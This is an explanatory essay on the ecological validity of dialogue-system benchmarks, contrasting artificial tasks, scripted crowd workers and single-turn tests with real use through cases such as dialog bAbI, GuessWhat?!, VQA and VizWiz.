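# Ecological validity of dialogue-system benchmarks: how artificial tasks, scripted participants and single-turn tests misjudge real use

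## What ecological validity means and how dialogue systems are tested

A dialogue system is a program that people use by exchanging messages in ordinary language, typed or spoken. Examples include telephone lines that give train times, Siri, the chat window on a shop's website, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers and developers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They mostly invent the tasks, and recruited people or other programs usually stand in for the users. Many benchmarks score only one reply to one message.

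Ecological validity is the degree to which a test result holds for the situations in which people use the system. If a booking assistant completes 90 per cent of the bookings in a test but 60 per cent of those that travellers request, the test has low ecological validity for that use. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have disagreed for decades over what it means and whether lifelike experiments are better, and much of that debate applies to dialogue systems.

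### The parts of a dialogue test

A dialogue test has a task, a participant who plays the user, an interface for exchanging messages, and a scoring rule. Any one of these can differ from real use even when the others closely match it.

Suppose a woman is using a dialogue system to book dinner near the station on Friday with a friend who doesn't eat meat. She has not settled on a time, she is typing on her phone while walking, and she will judge the system by whether she gets a table. A test of the same system might give a crowd worker (someone paid small amounts for short online jobs) a card that reads "cheap Italian restaurant, north of the city, four people". The crowd worker types at a desk, and a program checks each of the system's replies against a stored answer. The card fixes what the participant wants, so the tester knows which answer is right, and the automatic check makes the test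 inexpensive to repeat.

The woman is a prospective user, someone who has the need the system is meant to serve. The crowd worker is a role-playing participant, who acts out a need from written instructions. Those instructions are a script if they specify what the participant wants. Scripts often also specify the order in which to ask for it.

A program called a user simulator can also play the user. It receives a goal and writes the user's side of the conversation. Older simulators followed hand-written rules or statistics from recorded dialogues. Today the simulator is usually a language model with a prompt that describes a customer and their problem, as in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. A tester can rerun a thousand such conversations after every change to the system. The resulting score measures how the system performs with simulated customers, and it depends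 on how patient they are and how readily they volunteer information.

In Wizard-of-Oz collection, a hidden person plays the system. The user types a request, and the "wizard" turns it into a machine-readable command, such as a database query, and sends back the result. Researchers record the conversation and the wizard's commands, then use them to train and test a model. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) describes this as a way around a chicken-and-egg problem, because training data should come from the conditions of use, but nobody can use a system that does not exist yet. In the classic version, the user is led to believe that the wizard is a machine, because people adjust their language to the listener. De Vries and his colleagues doubted that anyone in 2020 would still believe this, because human wizards take so long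 to answer.

Many benchmarks use recordings of this kind to score systems turn by turn. The system receives the recorded conversation up to some point, including the wizard's good replies, and the scoring program grades only the next reply. A system that would have made a mistake at the third turn still starts the fourth from the wizard's correct reply, so the score doesn't measure whether the system recovers from its own mistakes or whether users tolerate them. This matters even for a system that gets 90 per cent of turns right. If its errors are independent, it gets through a six-turn conversation without a mistake only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9 to the sixth power).

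In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies and distinguished three things that researchers tend to conflate when reporting results. The construct is the idea of interest, such as user satisfaction. The operationalisation is the measurable form of that idea, such as whether the system met the user's expectations. The metric is the instrument used to measure it, such as a questionnaire. They found that researchers operationalised the same construct in many ways and sometimes used one name for different constructs. Two benchmarks that both report "quality" may therefore measure very different things, regardless of how well either reflects real use.

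### Brunswik's term and what became of it

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined "ecological validity" in the 1940s with a narrower meaning than it has today. He applied the term to the cues used in perception, not to experiments. A cue's ecological validity was the correlation between the cue and the property of the world it indicates, taken over the environment in which the perceiver lives. For example, a banana's colour would have high ecological validity as a cue to its ripeness, while the sticker on the peel would have a value near zero.

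Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for the question of whether an experiment's results carry over to other conditions. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) explains it as ordinary sampling theory applied to situations as well as people, so researchers may generalise only to the kinds of people and circumstances they have sampled. Psychologists followed this rule for people but ignored it for circumstances. In Hammond's example, a few hundred subjects judge the character of one person, and the researcher then reports how well people judge others in general, despite having sampled only one person to be judged. Dialogue tests risk the same mistake. If 2,000 participants work from the same ten scripts, the test still samples only ten tasks.

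By the 1970s psychologists were using "ecological validity" for the second question, whether findings hold outside the laboratory. The best-known case is Ulric Neisser's 1978 conference talk. As Kvavilashvili and Ellis (2004) recount in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, Neisser complained that memory researchers worked in artificial settings with materials that have few counterparts in everyday life, such as lists of unrelated words, and that their results were therefore unlikely to generalise.

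Hammond objects that this later use blurs two ideas that Brunswik kept apart, and that this has practical consequences. Representative design requires researchers to state the conditions they are interested in and then sample from them. The looser term lets them call an experiment valid because it seems like the "real world", a phrase Hammond thinks absurd because nobody has said what properties this world has. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, make a similar complaint after finding the term applied to stimuli, tasks, settings, results and even theories, seldom with a definition. They describe a late nineteenth-century dispute in which Wesley Mills said that cats shut in Edward Thorndike's small puzzle boxes could not behave naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without identifying anything specific that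 was wrong with them. Holleman and colleagues want researchers to name the context instead. In their own field, the study of where people look when they are around others, they would rather read about "cake-baking attention" and "waiting-room attention" than about attention in the real world.

Some writers accept the change of meaning. *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"* (Kihlstrom, 2021) credits the psychologist Martin Orne with adapting the term and defends both uses, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that it is not a problem in itself for terms to evolve. It is more concerned about researchers who treat ecological validity as a requirement to tick off in their own work or use the term to attack other people's.

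Research on dialogue systems has adopted the later sense of the term. De Vries and colleagues define ecological validity as the degree to which findings generalise to naturally occurring scenarios. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Mark Schmuckler's division of ecological validity into the content that goes into the system, the task it performs and the context of the interaction. It seems too late to restore Brunswik's original meaning, but Hammond's demand for stated conditions still applies, because "an ecologically valid chatbot benchmark" means very little until someone specifies which users and which tasks. Brunswik's idea also fits benchmarks rather well, since a benchmark score is a cue to a system's usefulness, which nobody can see directly, and the question is how closely the score tracks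 that usefulness.

### Resemblance and prediction

People call a test ecologically valid for two reasons. One is resemblance, which is how closely the test's task, participants and interface match those of real use. The other is prediction, which is how well its scores forecast results in real use, whether or not the test resembles it.

Neuropsychologists test memory or planning in a clinic and then advise on whether a patient can live alone or hold a job. They therefore distinguish a test's resemblance to daily life, which they call "verisimilitude", from its ability to predict daily functioning, or "veridicality". Horan, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, note that verisimilitude is a matter of judgement, while veridicality requires a correlation with some measure of everyday functioning. Traditional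 tests, such as matching symbols to digits against the clock, resemble almost nothing in daily life. In people with schizophrenia they still correlate weakly with daily functioning, at about 0.20 to 0.30, which accounts for 4 to 9 per cent of the variation between patients. Lifelike tests, such as running errands in a shopping centre, often improve the prediction, but Horan and colleagues stress that greater resemblance does not guarantee this.

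Memory research has clearer examples of artificial tasks that predict real-world results without resembling real situations. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus found that a forgotten list of nonsense syllables takes fewer repetitions to relearn than it took to learn. Kvavilashvili and Ellis point out that a study a century later found the same effect for the forgotten names of celebrities. Adolf Jost showed in 1897 that people recalled a list about three times as well after 24 repetitions spread over twelve days as after 24 repetitions over three days. Later researchers also found an advantage of spacing in school spelling lists, in statistics lectures and among postal workers learning to type postcodes.

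Natural tasks can also produce results that are hard to interpret. Some studies of everyday memory have asked people to make a phone call or post a card at an agreed time in their ordinary lives. The experimenter cannot see who wrote a note on the calendar, or who remembered but didn't bother, so it is hard to know what the results measure. *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory* (Banaji and Crowder, 1989) gives another example. Studies of people's own Christmas holidays tended to show better memory for pleasant events than for unpleasant ones, while laboratory studies showed that people remember both pleasant and unpleasant material better than neutral material. The holiday result may be partly because people go over their pleasant memories more often.

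Banaji and Crowder sort research into a two-by-two table by whether its methods are lifelike or contrived and whether its results are general or limited. Everyone agrees that the best combination is lifelike methods with general results and the worst is contrived methods with limited results. Of the other two, Banaji and Crowder choose contrived methods with general results over lifelike methods with limited results, without hesitation. Kvavilashvili and Ellis are friendlier to everyday research but agree that generalisability is the more important half of ecological validity. They add that researchers must demonstrate it by repeating the finding outside the laboratory, and that few had done so.

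Researchers still skip that step, and a realistic test makes it easier to skip. *Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* (2024) covers 32 articles whose authors said their results showed the ecological validity of a new, lifelike test of planning and self-control. Only 19 of the 32 based the claim on the test's ability to predict how patients function. The others used evidence such as correlations with other tests or participants' comments.

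The memory examples only partly support artificial dialogue tests. The direction of the effect carried over from Jost's syllables to the post office, where spaced practice again beat massed practice, but the postal workers did not have to recall three times as much for the finding to hold. A researcher who uses an artificial benchmark to find out whether one training method beats another is also making a claim about direction, and may be justified. A developer who quotes "90 per cent" to a customer implies more, namely that the figure itself will apply in real use.

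### Score gap and rank change

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two booking assistants, A and B, are tested and then put into service. Their score in both settings is the percentage of conversations in which the user got the booking they wanted.

| System | Score in the test | Result in use | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 85 | 70 | 15 |

The score gap is the difference between a system's result in the test and its result in use. Here both systems do worse in use, A by 30 points and B by 15. A also beats B in the test but does worse than B in use, which is a rank change. A company that chose A because of its test result would serve ten fewer customers per hundred than if it had chosen B.

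A test can misjudge how well systems perform and still rank them correctly, or the reverse. Suppose system A scores 90 on a test and system B scores 85. If both score 25 points lower in real use, the test overstated their performance but ranked them correctly. If A instead scores 86 in real use and B scores 88, the test was close on both scores but ranked them wrongly. Someone choosing between two systems needs the ranking to be right, but someone deciding whether to let any system handle medical questions needs accurate scores, because even the best system may be inadequate.

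With more than two systems, a rank correlation measures how closely the orders agree. Wang and colleagues use Spearman's version and call it "rank stability". With no ties, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. For A and B alone, it is −1, a complete reversal. Adding a third system that finishes last both times raises it to 0.5, although A and B are still reversed. The coefficient also ignores score gaps, so it would be 1 if every system lost 40 points.

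The subtraction only makes sense if both figures use the same scale. If the test counts correct database queries and the service collects satisfaction ratings, 90 minus 60 is meaningless, though one can still compare how the two measures rank the systems. Chance could also easily explain B's ten-point lead in use if each figure in the table came from 100 separate conversations, because the lead would have a standard error of nearly seven points. With 1,000 conversations, the standard error would be about two points. Even then, A's customers might have brought harder requests than B's, since conditions in use are often less controlled than in tests.

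### An ideal procedure and five departures from it

De Vries and colleagues brought this discussion to dialogue research in 2020. Their subject was what they call language user interfaces, meaning systems that help with a concrete task; they left out chatbots for entertainment. Machine learning had created a hunger for data. The careful studies of earlier decades had mostly yielded tens to hundreds of utterances each, companies kept the logs of their assistants private, and researchers had turned to cheaper ways of producing dialogues in bulk. Against this practice the paper sets a procedure in four steps:

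1. Find a group of people who would benefit from using language for some task, compared with the interfaces they already have.
2. Collect conversations about that task, and the matching commands, by the Wizard-of-Oz method.
3. Train a model on them.
4. Let people from the same group use the trained system and assess how satisfied they are, in comparison with a traditional interface or a rival model.

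Hammond asks for a stated population and task, and the first step comes close to this. The last step returns to the same people. The paper then lists five common deviations.

The first is synthetic language, which is text generated by a grammar or a set of templates. BabyAI, a benchmark of instructions to a simulated agent, has a vocabulary of a few dozen words. Larger grammars can instead string together so many clauses that a reader can't follow them. The restaurant conversations in dialog bAbI also come from templates.

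The second deviation is the use of artificial tasks. Some are games, such as GuessWhat?!, in which players find a hidden object in a picture. Others look more practical than they are. In Room2Room, a robot follows detailed directions through a building, such as going up the stairs and past the piano, to an arbitrary spot. A household robot's owner would more likely tell it to fetch something and let it work out the route.

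Third, the people who supply the language are often not prospective users. Sighted crowd workers wrote the questions for VQA, a set of questions about images that drew partly on the needs of blind people. For Spider, a benchmark of database questions, 11 computer science students wrote 20 to 50 questions per database to cover certain query patterns. The students were not looking for information, and some of their questions read like database queries translated into English with the column names left in.

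The fourth deviation is the use of scripts, which prime participants to reuse the wording of their instructions. De Vries and colleagues take their main example from MultiWOZ, a collection of booking dialogues. They also found priming in CoSQL, where participants were supposed to explore a database freely. One participant, whose prompt was about the earliest date of any insurance claim, asked when the earliest claim was made.

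The last is the single-turn interface. Natural Questions and MS MARCO consist of questions people typed into a search engine, so the needs behind them are real, but each question stands alone. People who can continue a conversation do so, and they rely on what was said earlier. In a 1983 study that simulated a sales assistant, a user asked for the largest disk under $40,000 and then asked "The largest under $50,000?", which makes sense only after the first question. In a later Wizard-of-Oz study of database questions, 36 per cent of the questions depended on their context.

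The paper's recommendations are milder than its criticisms. De Vries and colleagues would like researchers to build tasks in places that already have many users, such as the game Minecraft, or to create services that could attract them, such as a way for citizens to query government statistics. As a first step, they would accept realistic test data alone. A small set of real conversations is affordable, and it would measure how well a system, even one trained on artificial data, works in real use. They also advise against pursuing small improvements on benchmarks with low ecological validity, since nobody knows whether such gains carry over to users, but they grant that artificial tasks can be useful for trying out new ideas about learning. Each of the three had helped make a benchmark that the paper criticizes: de Vries GuessWhat?!, Bahdanau BabyAI, and Manning GQA, a set of synthetic questions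 about images.

De Vries and colleagues define ecological validity in terms of prediction, but their five deviations are all failures of resemblance. Linking the two requires evidence that a benchmark with a given deviation misjudges systems, and they offer little. They chose a few projects to illustrate each point, read through the dialogues and quoted what looked unnatural. They are suitably careful in saying that models trained on MultiWOZ will "possibly", perhaps even "likely", have trouble with conversations that the scripts did not cover. The clearest evidence on performance that they cite comes from other researchers, who found that models built for VQA struggled with questions from blind people. For the remaining deviations, they give reasons to expect a score gap but do not estimate its size.

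## Generated dialogues and invented games: dialog bAbI and GuessWhat?!

Dialog bAbI is a set of restaurant-booking conversations in which a program writes both sides. *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Bordes, Boureau and Weston, 2016) introduced it and also tested the same methods on recorded phone calls. The results give a first figure for the score gap that de Vries and his colleagues expected but did not measure.

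Booking systems at the time mostly filled in hand-defined slots, such as cuisine and price. Bordes and colleagues wanted to know whether a system could instead learn the whole task from example conversations. They chose restaurant booking because hand-built systems already did it well, and they said explicitly that they were not trying to improve it.

### How the program writes a booking

The program starts from an invented database of restaurants. To create a user, it picks a cuisine, a city, a price range and a party size at random, then inserts them into sentence patterns. The user has 43 patterns, with up to four ways of saying a given thing, while the bot has 20, with only one way of saying each thing.

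Five tasks use this material. In Task 1 the bot asks for whatever the user has left out, in a fixed order, and then issues an API call (here, a database query). In Task 2 the user changes the request between one and four times. In Task 3 the bot offers restaurants from the highest rating down, and the user accepts each with a probability of 25 per cent. In Task 4 the user asks for a phone number or an address, and Task 5 combines the first four tasks into a full conversation.

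De Vries and colleagues reprint a Task 2 conversation in which the user asks for a moderately priced British restaurant in Rome for eight people. The user then changes the party size to six, the city to Bombay, the cuisine to Italian and finally the price to expensive. The bot replies to each change with "sure is there anything else to update", and neither side remarks that every detail of the original request has changed.

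People on the phone changed their minds differently. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) describes the calls that Bordes and colleagues used for comparison. Callers changed some part of the request in about 40 per cent of these calls, nearly always the food. Fewer than 4 per cent of calls included a change of area, and fewer than 4 per cent included a change of price. Some of the changes came from the callers' instructions, which required them to look for an alternative when no restaurant matched.

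Other generated datasets have their own oddities. One question in CFQ, a set of database questions built from a grammar, asks whether someone's sibling married one person, influenced three members of a film's crew and also influenced a fourth person. BabyAI's designers avoided such convoluted sentences by restricting "and" and "then". CLEVR's designers wrote the templates for its questions about images by hand, so the only pronouns are the ones they thought to include.

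### From generated users to phone calls

Task 6 of dialog bAbI consists of the phone calls, converted into the same format. The callers were paid crowd workers who role-played assigned tasks but chose their own words. Bordes and colleagues trained each learning method separately on each task, so their comparison shows how well a method does when it is trained and tested on the same kind of conversation. It doesn't show how a system trained on generated users would do with human callers.

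At every turn, the system picks a reply from a list of thousands, and the reply counts as correct if it matches the one in the original dialogue. A dialogue counts as correct only if every reply in it is correct.

| Method | Task 5, replies (%) | Task 5, whole dialogues (%) | Task 6, replies (%) | Task 6, whole dialogues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 100 | 100 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Memory Network | 96.1 | 49.4 | 41.1 | 0 |
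| Supervised embeddings | 75.4 | 0 | 22.6 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 57.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 0 |
| Word matching | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |

The Memory Network is a neural network that stores the conversation and looks up the relevant parts before it replies. Supervised embeddings score each candidate reply with learned word representations. The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar message in the training data and copies the reply it received, and word matching looks for shared words.

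The Memory Network's per-reply accuracy falls by 55 points from Task 5 to Task 6. Its score of zero for whole Task 6 dialogues adds little information, because a conversation has about eight bot replies and 0.411 to the eighth power is less than one in a thousand. The same calculation for Task 5, with about 18 replies, gives 49 per cent, almost exactly the observed figure.

The top-ranked method differs between the generated tasks and the phone calls, partly because the rule-based programs used on them were different. The generated tasks are fully predictable, so a programmer can write rules that solve them perfectly. For the phone calls, Bordes and colleagues had to write a separate program of 28 rules by studying the training data. The other four methods rank in the same order on both, and also on a third set of conversations, in which customers of an online concierge service typed requests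 to human staff. Bordes and colleagues conclude that the generated data can serve as "an effective evaluation proxy".

That seems too generous, because the four methods differ so much in sophistication that almost any reasonable test would put word matching last and the Memory Network first. Closer comparisons on the generated tasks carried over less well to the phone calls. Supervised embeddings led the nearest-neighbour method by 18 points on Task 5 but by only 0.7 on the phone calls. Bordes and colleagues also refined the Memory Network to help it recognise names from the database. This raised its score from 59.5 to 100 per cent on Task 4, and from 65.5 to 77.7 per cent on Task 5 with unfamiliar restaurants. On the phone calls, the network scored 41.1 per cent without the refinement and 41.0 with it.

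### Other explanations for the drop

Task 5 and Task 6 differ in more than the use of synthetic language. Henderson and colleagues had callers talk to speech recognisers, one of which they had deliberately made worse to imitate conditions in a car. In the test calls, the recognisers made about 29 errors per hundred words. Bordes and colleagues built the users' messages from transcriptions of what callers said, but kept the phone system's original replies as the "correct" ones, even when the system had misrecognised the caller's words. If a caller asked for one cuisine and the system recognised another, a model that responded sensibly to the caller would be marked wrong.

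The test calls also came from a different phone system. Henderson and colleagues kept one dialogue manager, the component that decides what to say next, out of the training data to test how other components coped with unfamiliar conditions. A Task 6 model therefore learns to imitate one system and is scored on how well it imitates another. Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017) noticed the mismatch in *Hybrid Code Networks*, when they tested a neural network combined with about 250 lines of hand-written code. It got every dialogue right on Task 5 with unfamiliar restaurants, but on Task 6 it got at most 55.6 per cent of replies and 1.9 per cent of dialogues right. They also found that the phone system sometimes announced that no restaurant matched without first querying the database, so a model could not look up the answer.

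Models lose some points on human conversations for replies that are plainly acceptable. In one concierge chat, the recorded reply was "i'll check", and the Memory Network's first choice was "i'm on it". Bordes and colleagues allowed for this by accepting a concierge answer if the recorded reply was among the model's top ten, but the best method still scored only 16.7 per cent. They made no such allowance on Task 6. A perfect booking assistant's score there is unknown, but it would probably be well below 100 per cent.

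Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon (2017), in *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data*, isolated the effect of language by changing only the language in Task 1. They added hesitations, restarts and corrections, such as "with french food uhm sorry with spanish food", and checked whether the final database query was right. A Memory Network trained on the original conversations and a parser built on a hand-designed grammar both scored 100 per cent without these disfluencies. With them, the parser still scored 100 per cent, but the Memory Network fell to 28. Training the network on 1,000 conversations with the same kinds of disfluency raised its score to 53 per cent, and training it on 100,000 raised it to 80.5.

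Ganhotra, Moore and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Naturalistic Variation in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, added exchanges to the Task 5 conversations instead of rewording the sentences. For example, the user asks whether the bot takes reservations before making one, or says that the bot has misunderstood. The booking stayed the same, and they scored only the replies that were in the original conversation. They tested two neural systems, and the share of whole dialogues correct fell from 88.5 to 12.7 per cent for GLMP and from 67.2 to 37.9 per cent for BossNet, so the system that did better on the original dialogues did worse on the altered ones.

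Both experiments show that fluent, cooperative users can hide large weaknesses, but neither measures how much performance drops in real use. Shalyminov and colleagues took their disfluencies from fixed templates. Ganhotra and colleagues inserted a request to hear more about the bot's abilities into 811 of 1,000 conversations, and it's hard to believe that four in five diners would ask for that. They conclude that such variation "will result in lower than expected performance" in production. Their results make this plausible, but they had no production data.

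### A game that nobody needs to play

*GuessWhat?!* (de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues, 2016) uses dialogues between people, but their purpose is invented. Two crowd workers see the same photograph of three to twenty objects. One, the oracle, knows which object is the target. The other asks questions that the oracle can answer with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and sees the list of objects only when ready to guess. In one game, with a photograph taken in the snow, the questioner found out that the target was not a person but something a person was wearing or holding, that it was a snowboard but not the red one, and that the person in blue had it.

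More than 10,000 people played 155,280 games, asking an average of about five questions per game. They found the object in 84.6 per cent of the games. The success rate fell from 95 per cent with three objects in the picture to about 70 per cent with twenty.

No automatic measure of open-ended conversation agreed well with human judgement, but in GuessWhat?! a program can check whether a player picked the right object. Success also depends on the whole conversation, so the test covers more than single replies.

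In their 2020 paper, de Vries and colleagues object that people would not naturally use an interface like that of GuessWhat?!. They say the same of CerealBar, in which two players collect cards in a toy three-dimensional world and one gives the other instructions. GuessWhat?! also has no counterpart in service, so no one can calculate the gap between test scores and real use, as they could for a booking system. Its scores can only be informative about something other than the game itself.

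### The case for artificial tests

*In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook, answered a similar complaint that laboratory experiments could be dismissed because their participants were unrepresentative or their settings artificial. Mook replied that many experimenters are testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, not trying to predict what happens outside it. He added that an artificial result can be interesting because it shows "what can occur, even if it rarely does", and that when researchers do generalise, the artificiality sometimes strengthens their case.

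In dialog bAbI, the Memory Network got every Task 2 dialogue right without being given labels for what the user wanted at each turn. This result shows what this kind of network can learn, even though real diners don't move a dinner from Rome to Bombay. On Task 3, the network couldn't learn to offer restaurants in order of rating, and only 2 per cent of its dialogues were fully correct. The artificial setting makes this failure more informative, because the users never made typing errors or wandered off the subject. If a method can't sort a list under those conditions, a developer has good reason to doubt that it will do so for real customers.

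Mook's argument does not cover the claim that the generated tasks are a good proxy for real ones, which is a prediction about other settings and needs evidence from them. In *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), another defence of laboratory work, Berkowitz and Donnerstein agree that whether results generalise is an empirical question. They add that the meaning participants give to their actions matters more than how lifelike the setting looks. This somewhat strengthens the case for GuessWhat?!. Unlike crowd workers with a booking card, who don't want a table, its players wanted to find the object, if only for the bonus. The ten keenest played over 2,000 games each.

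Schlangen, in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (2023), goes further and recommends games as measuring instruments. He defines a dialogue game as a constructed activity with a clear beginning and end, in which players pursue a set goal mainly by producing and understanding language. He contrasts this with a household robot that helps to assemble furniture. Such a robot would be useful but would make a bad test, because a failure might come from its grip or vision as easily as from its understanding of "the other one". A game's designer can limit how much world knowledge the players need. Players can also ask each other what they meant, which a fixed list of questions and answers doesn't allow.

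Schlangen takes the main objection from the philosopher John Haugeland. SHRDLU, a program from the early 1970s, fluently discussed and moved toy blocks in a simulated world, but Haugeland thought that simplifying the world had removed everything difficult. Physicists can ignore friction because its effects are small and they know where to find them, but he wrote that the blocks world resembles a playroom "more as a paper plane approximates a duck". Schlangen accepts the warning and proposes specifying which abilities a game requires, according to an explicit model of language understanding. He also notes that different measures of the same ability should correlate.

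The first results on GuessWhat?! show the value of controlling a program's inputs. The best program for the oracle's role answered 78.5 per cent of questions correctly without receiving the picture, although the game was supposed to require an understanding of pictures. It used only the question and the target's category and position, and adding the part of the photograph that showed the target made it slightly less accurate. The score alone would have suggested that the program understood pictures. De Vries and his co-authors could tell that it didn't because they could remove inputs one at a time, which is much harder to do with a robot in someone's kitchen.

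The defence therefore justifies conclusions about what a method can learn and which change in the input makes it fail, but not quoting a percentage as a forecast or choosing between two products because their scores differ by a few points. Those uses require a test, which can be small, on people who have the need in question. Williams and colleagues also worked with logs from their company's customer-support system, including conversations with people who could not get into their accounts. They had only 56 of these for training, so they added 325 generated conversations in which the customer always gave an expected answer. They then tested the system on 60 conversations with real customers and found that the generated ones had helped a good deal.

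## Questions from crowd workers and from blind users: VQA and VizWiz

VQA (Visual Question Answering) is a set of questions that sighted people wrote about photographs. Unlike GuessWhat?!, it has a clear counterpart in real life, since blind people photograph things around them and ask what the pictures show. VizWiz is a collection of those questions. Researchers have tested the same models on both datasets, so the results measure what a benchmark can miss when the people asking don't need the answers.

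### Questions meant to stump a robot

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) wanted a task that was hard for AI but easy to score. They mentioned two groups who might use such a system, visually impaired people and intelligence analysts. Their 205,000 photographs came from COCO, a collection of amateur pictures from Flickr.

Crowd workers wrote three questions about each photograph. In pilot tests, Agrawal and colleagues asked for questions that would trouble a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot", and found that the robot prompt produced the most interesting ones. The final instructions said that the robot could already name every object and recognise scenes, colours and facial expressions. Workers had to stump it with a question that any human could easily answer from the picture. One worker asked what a woman's moustache was made of, and another asked whether someone had 20/20 vision.

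This is a sensible way to get difficult questions, but it discourages the most useful ones. A worker who believes the robot can name every object has no reason to ask "What is this?", the most common question in VizWiz.

Ten other workers then answered each question in a few words. A model gets full marks if its answer exactly matches those of at least three workers, two thirds if it matches two and one third if it matches one. The best model in the 2015 paper scored 57.8 per cent, but a version that never received the picture scored 50.4. A later edition, VQA 2.0, added similar photographs for which the same question has a different answer, which makes it harder to guess the answer from the question alone.

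### Questions from people who needed the answer

*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) took its data from a phone app released in 2011. A blind user took a photograph, recorded a spoken question and got an answer from crowd workers or other helpers. Over four years, 11,045 people asked about 72,000 questions, and the published dataset contains 31,173 of them. Gurari and colleagues had workers transcribe the recordings and write ten new answers to each question, so they could use the VQA scoring rule.

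The blind users wanted to know what type of soup they were holding, whether a foundation contained sunscreen, or what temperature the oven was set to. Many said "please" or "thank you". Some recordings started late and missed the beginning of the question, as in "oven set to thanks?".

| | VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer | Sighted amateur | Blind person who asks the question |
| Form of question | Typed | Spoken |
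| Questions with an uncommon first word (%) | 13.4 (VQA 2.0) | 27.9 |
| Questions answered "yes" or "no" (%) | 38.4 | 4.8 |
| Questions answered with a number (%) | 12.3 | 1.7 |

For 28.6 per cent of VizWiz questions, at least half of the answers said that the question was unanswerable or the image unsuitable. Some pictures were blurred or had a finger over the lens, and others showed the wrong side of a packet when the user wanted the expiry date. VQA excluded such questions by instructing crowd workers to write ones that people could easily answer. Singh, Natarajan and colleagues (2019), in *Towards VQA Models That Can Read*, put the share of unanswerable VizWiz questions at 58 per cent, but 28.6 per cent is Gurari and colleagues' own count.

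Blind users' questions also often require reading text. De Vries and colleagues put the share at 21 per cent, a figure that Singh and colleagues trace to a 2010 study of the app and give as "up to 21%". *ROSA* (2025), a study of text reading in photographs, found about 6,300 answerable questions in the published VizWiz dataset, roughly a fifth of the collection, for which at least three of five annotators agreed that the answer required reading. Singh and colleagues describe such questions as infrequent in VQA.

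VizWiz is not a perfect sample of blind people's needs either. Gurari and colleagues removed more than 7,000 questions, mostly to protect people's privacy, including ones involving prescriptions and addressed mail, which a blind person living alone may particularly need to read. Models are also scored on their agreement with crowd workers, who never found out whether their answers would have helped the person who asked.

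### What the 2018 scores measured

Gurari and colleagues tested three question-answering methods that had done well on VQA. When trained only on VQA 2.0, all three scored about 14 per cent on VizWiz. One of them, which locates objects in the picture before answering, scored 65.3 per cent on VQA 2.0 but 13.4 per cent on VizWiz. Further training on VizWiz raised its VizWiz score to 47.5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for people.

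The gap reflects the model's visual ability less than it seems to. The model chose from the 3,000 most common answers in VQA, and only 824 of the 3,000 most common VizWiz answers were on that list. It also had little training in identifying unanswerable questions. In the breakdown by answer type, these made up 34.6 per cent of VizWiz questions, and further training raised the model's accuracy on them from 6.0 to 77.6 per cent. This gain accounts for nearly three quarters of its overall improvement. On the remaining questions combined, its accuracy rose only from about 17 to 32 per cent.

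The model trained on VQA scored 58.2 per cent on yes-or-no questions, almost as much as the 59.6 per cent it scored when trained on VizWiz alone. Training on the crowd workers' questions was therefore of some use to blind people, but mainly for yes-or-no questions, which they seldom asked.

### Whether progress on VQA carried over

A developer who would retrain a model anyway also needs to know whether a model design that works better on VQA works better for blind users. To test this, Cao, Seelman and colleagues trained seven models, published between 2017 and 2021, on each dataset (*What's Different between Visual Question Answering for Machine "Understanding" Versus for Accessibility?*, 2022). Over that period, accuracy rose from 65.2 to 71.6 per cent on VQA 2.0 and from 43.8 to 48.8 per cent on VizWiz. The relative improvements were about equal.

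VQA has far more training questions than VizWiz, so Cao and colleagues also trained the models on a random subset of VQA the same size as VizWiz's training set. The earliest models then scored about 44 per cent on both. By 2021 accuracy had risen nearly 19 points on the crowd workers' questions in the reduced VQA, to 62.4 per cent, but only 5 points on the blind users' questions in VizWiz, to 48.8 per cent. Cao and colleagues suspect that researchers had fitted their designs to VQA by keeping whatever raised the score there.

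That is a plausible explanation, but part of the difference may come from the scoring. When Cao and colleagues examined questions on which the models scored zero, they often found that the problem was in the reference answers or the scoring rule, not the model. A VizWiz question may have several good answers that differ in wording or detail, and the rule gives credit only for exact matches. Even so, the models improved more at recognising colours than at reading. Using labels from *Vision Skills Needed to Answer Visual Questions* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2020), Cao and colleagues found that the 2021 model had improved on 63 per cent of the colour questions that the 2017 model got completely wrong, but on only 34 per cent of those that required reading.

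### Who asks and who takes the picture

VQA and VizWiz differ in both who asks the questions and who takes the photographs, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters more. A dataset of questions that sighted people ask about their own photographs when they want to know something would help, but *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports that its author could not find one. Other experiments come closer to changing one factor at a time.

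Singh and colleagues had sighted workers look at photographs of things like billboards and traffic signs and write questions that required reading to answer. The model Pythia, which scored 68.7 per cent on VQA 2.0, scored 13.0 per cent on these questions, while people scored 85. The photographs were clear, so poor photography cannot explain the failure. The models had not learned to read, and researchers using VQA had little reason to notice.

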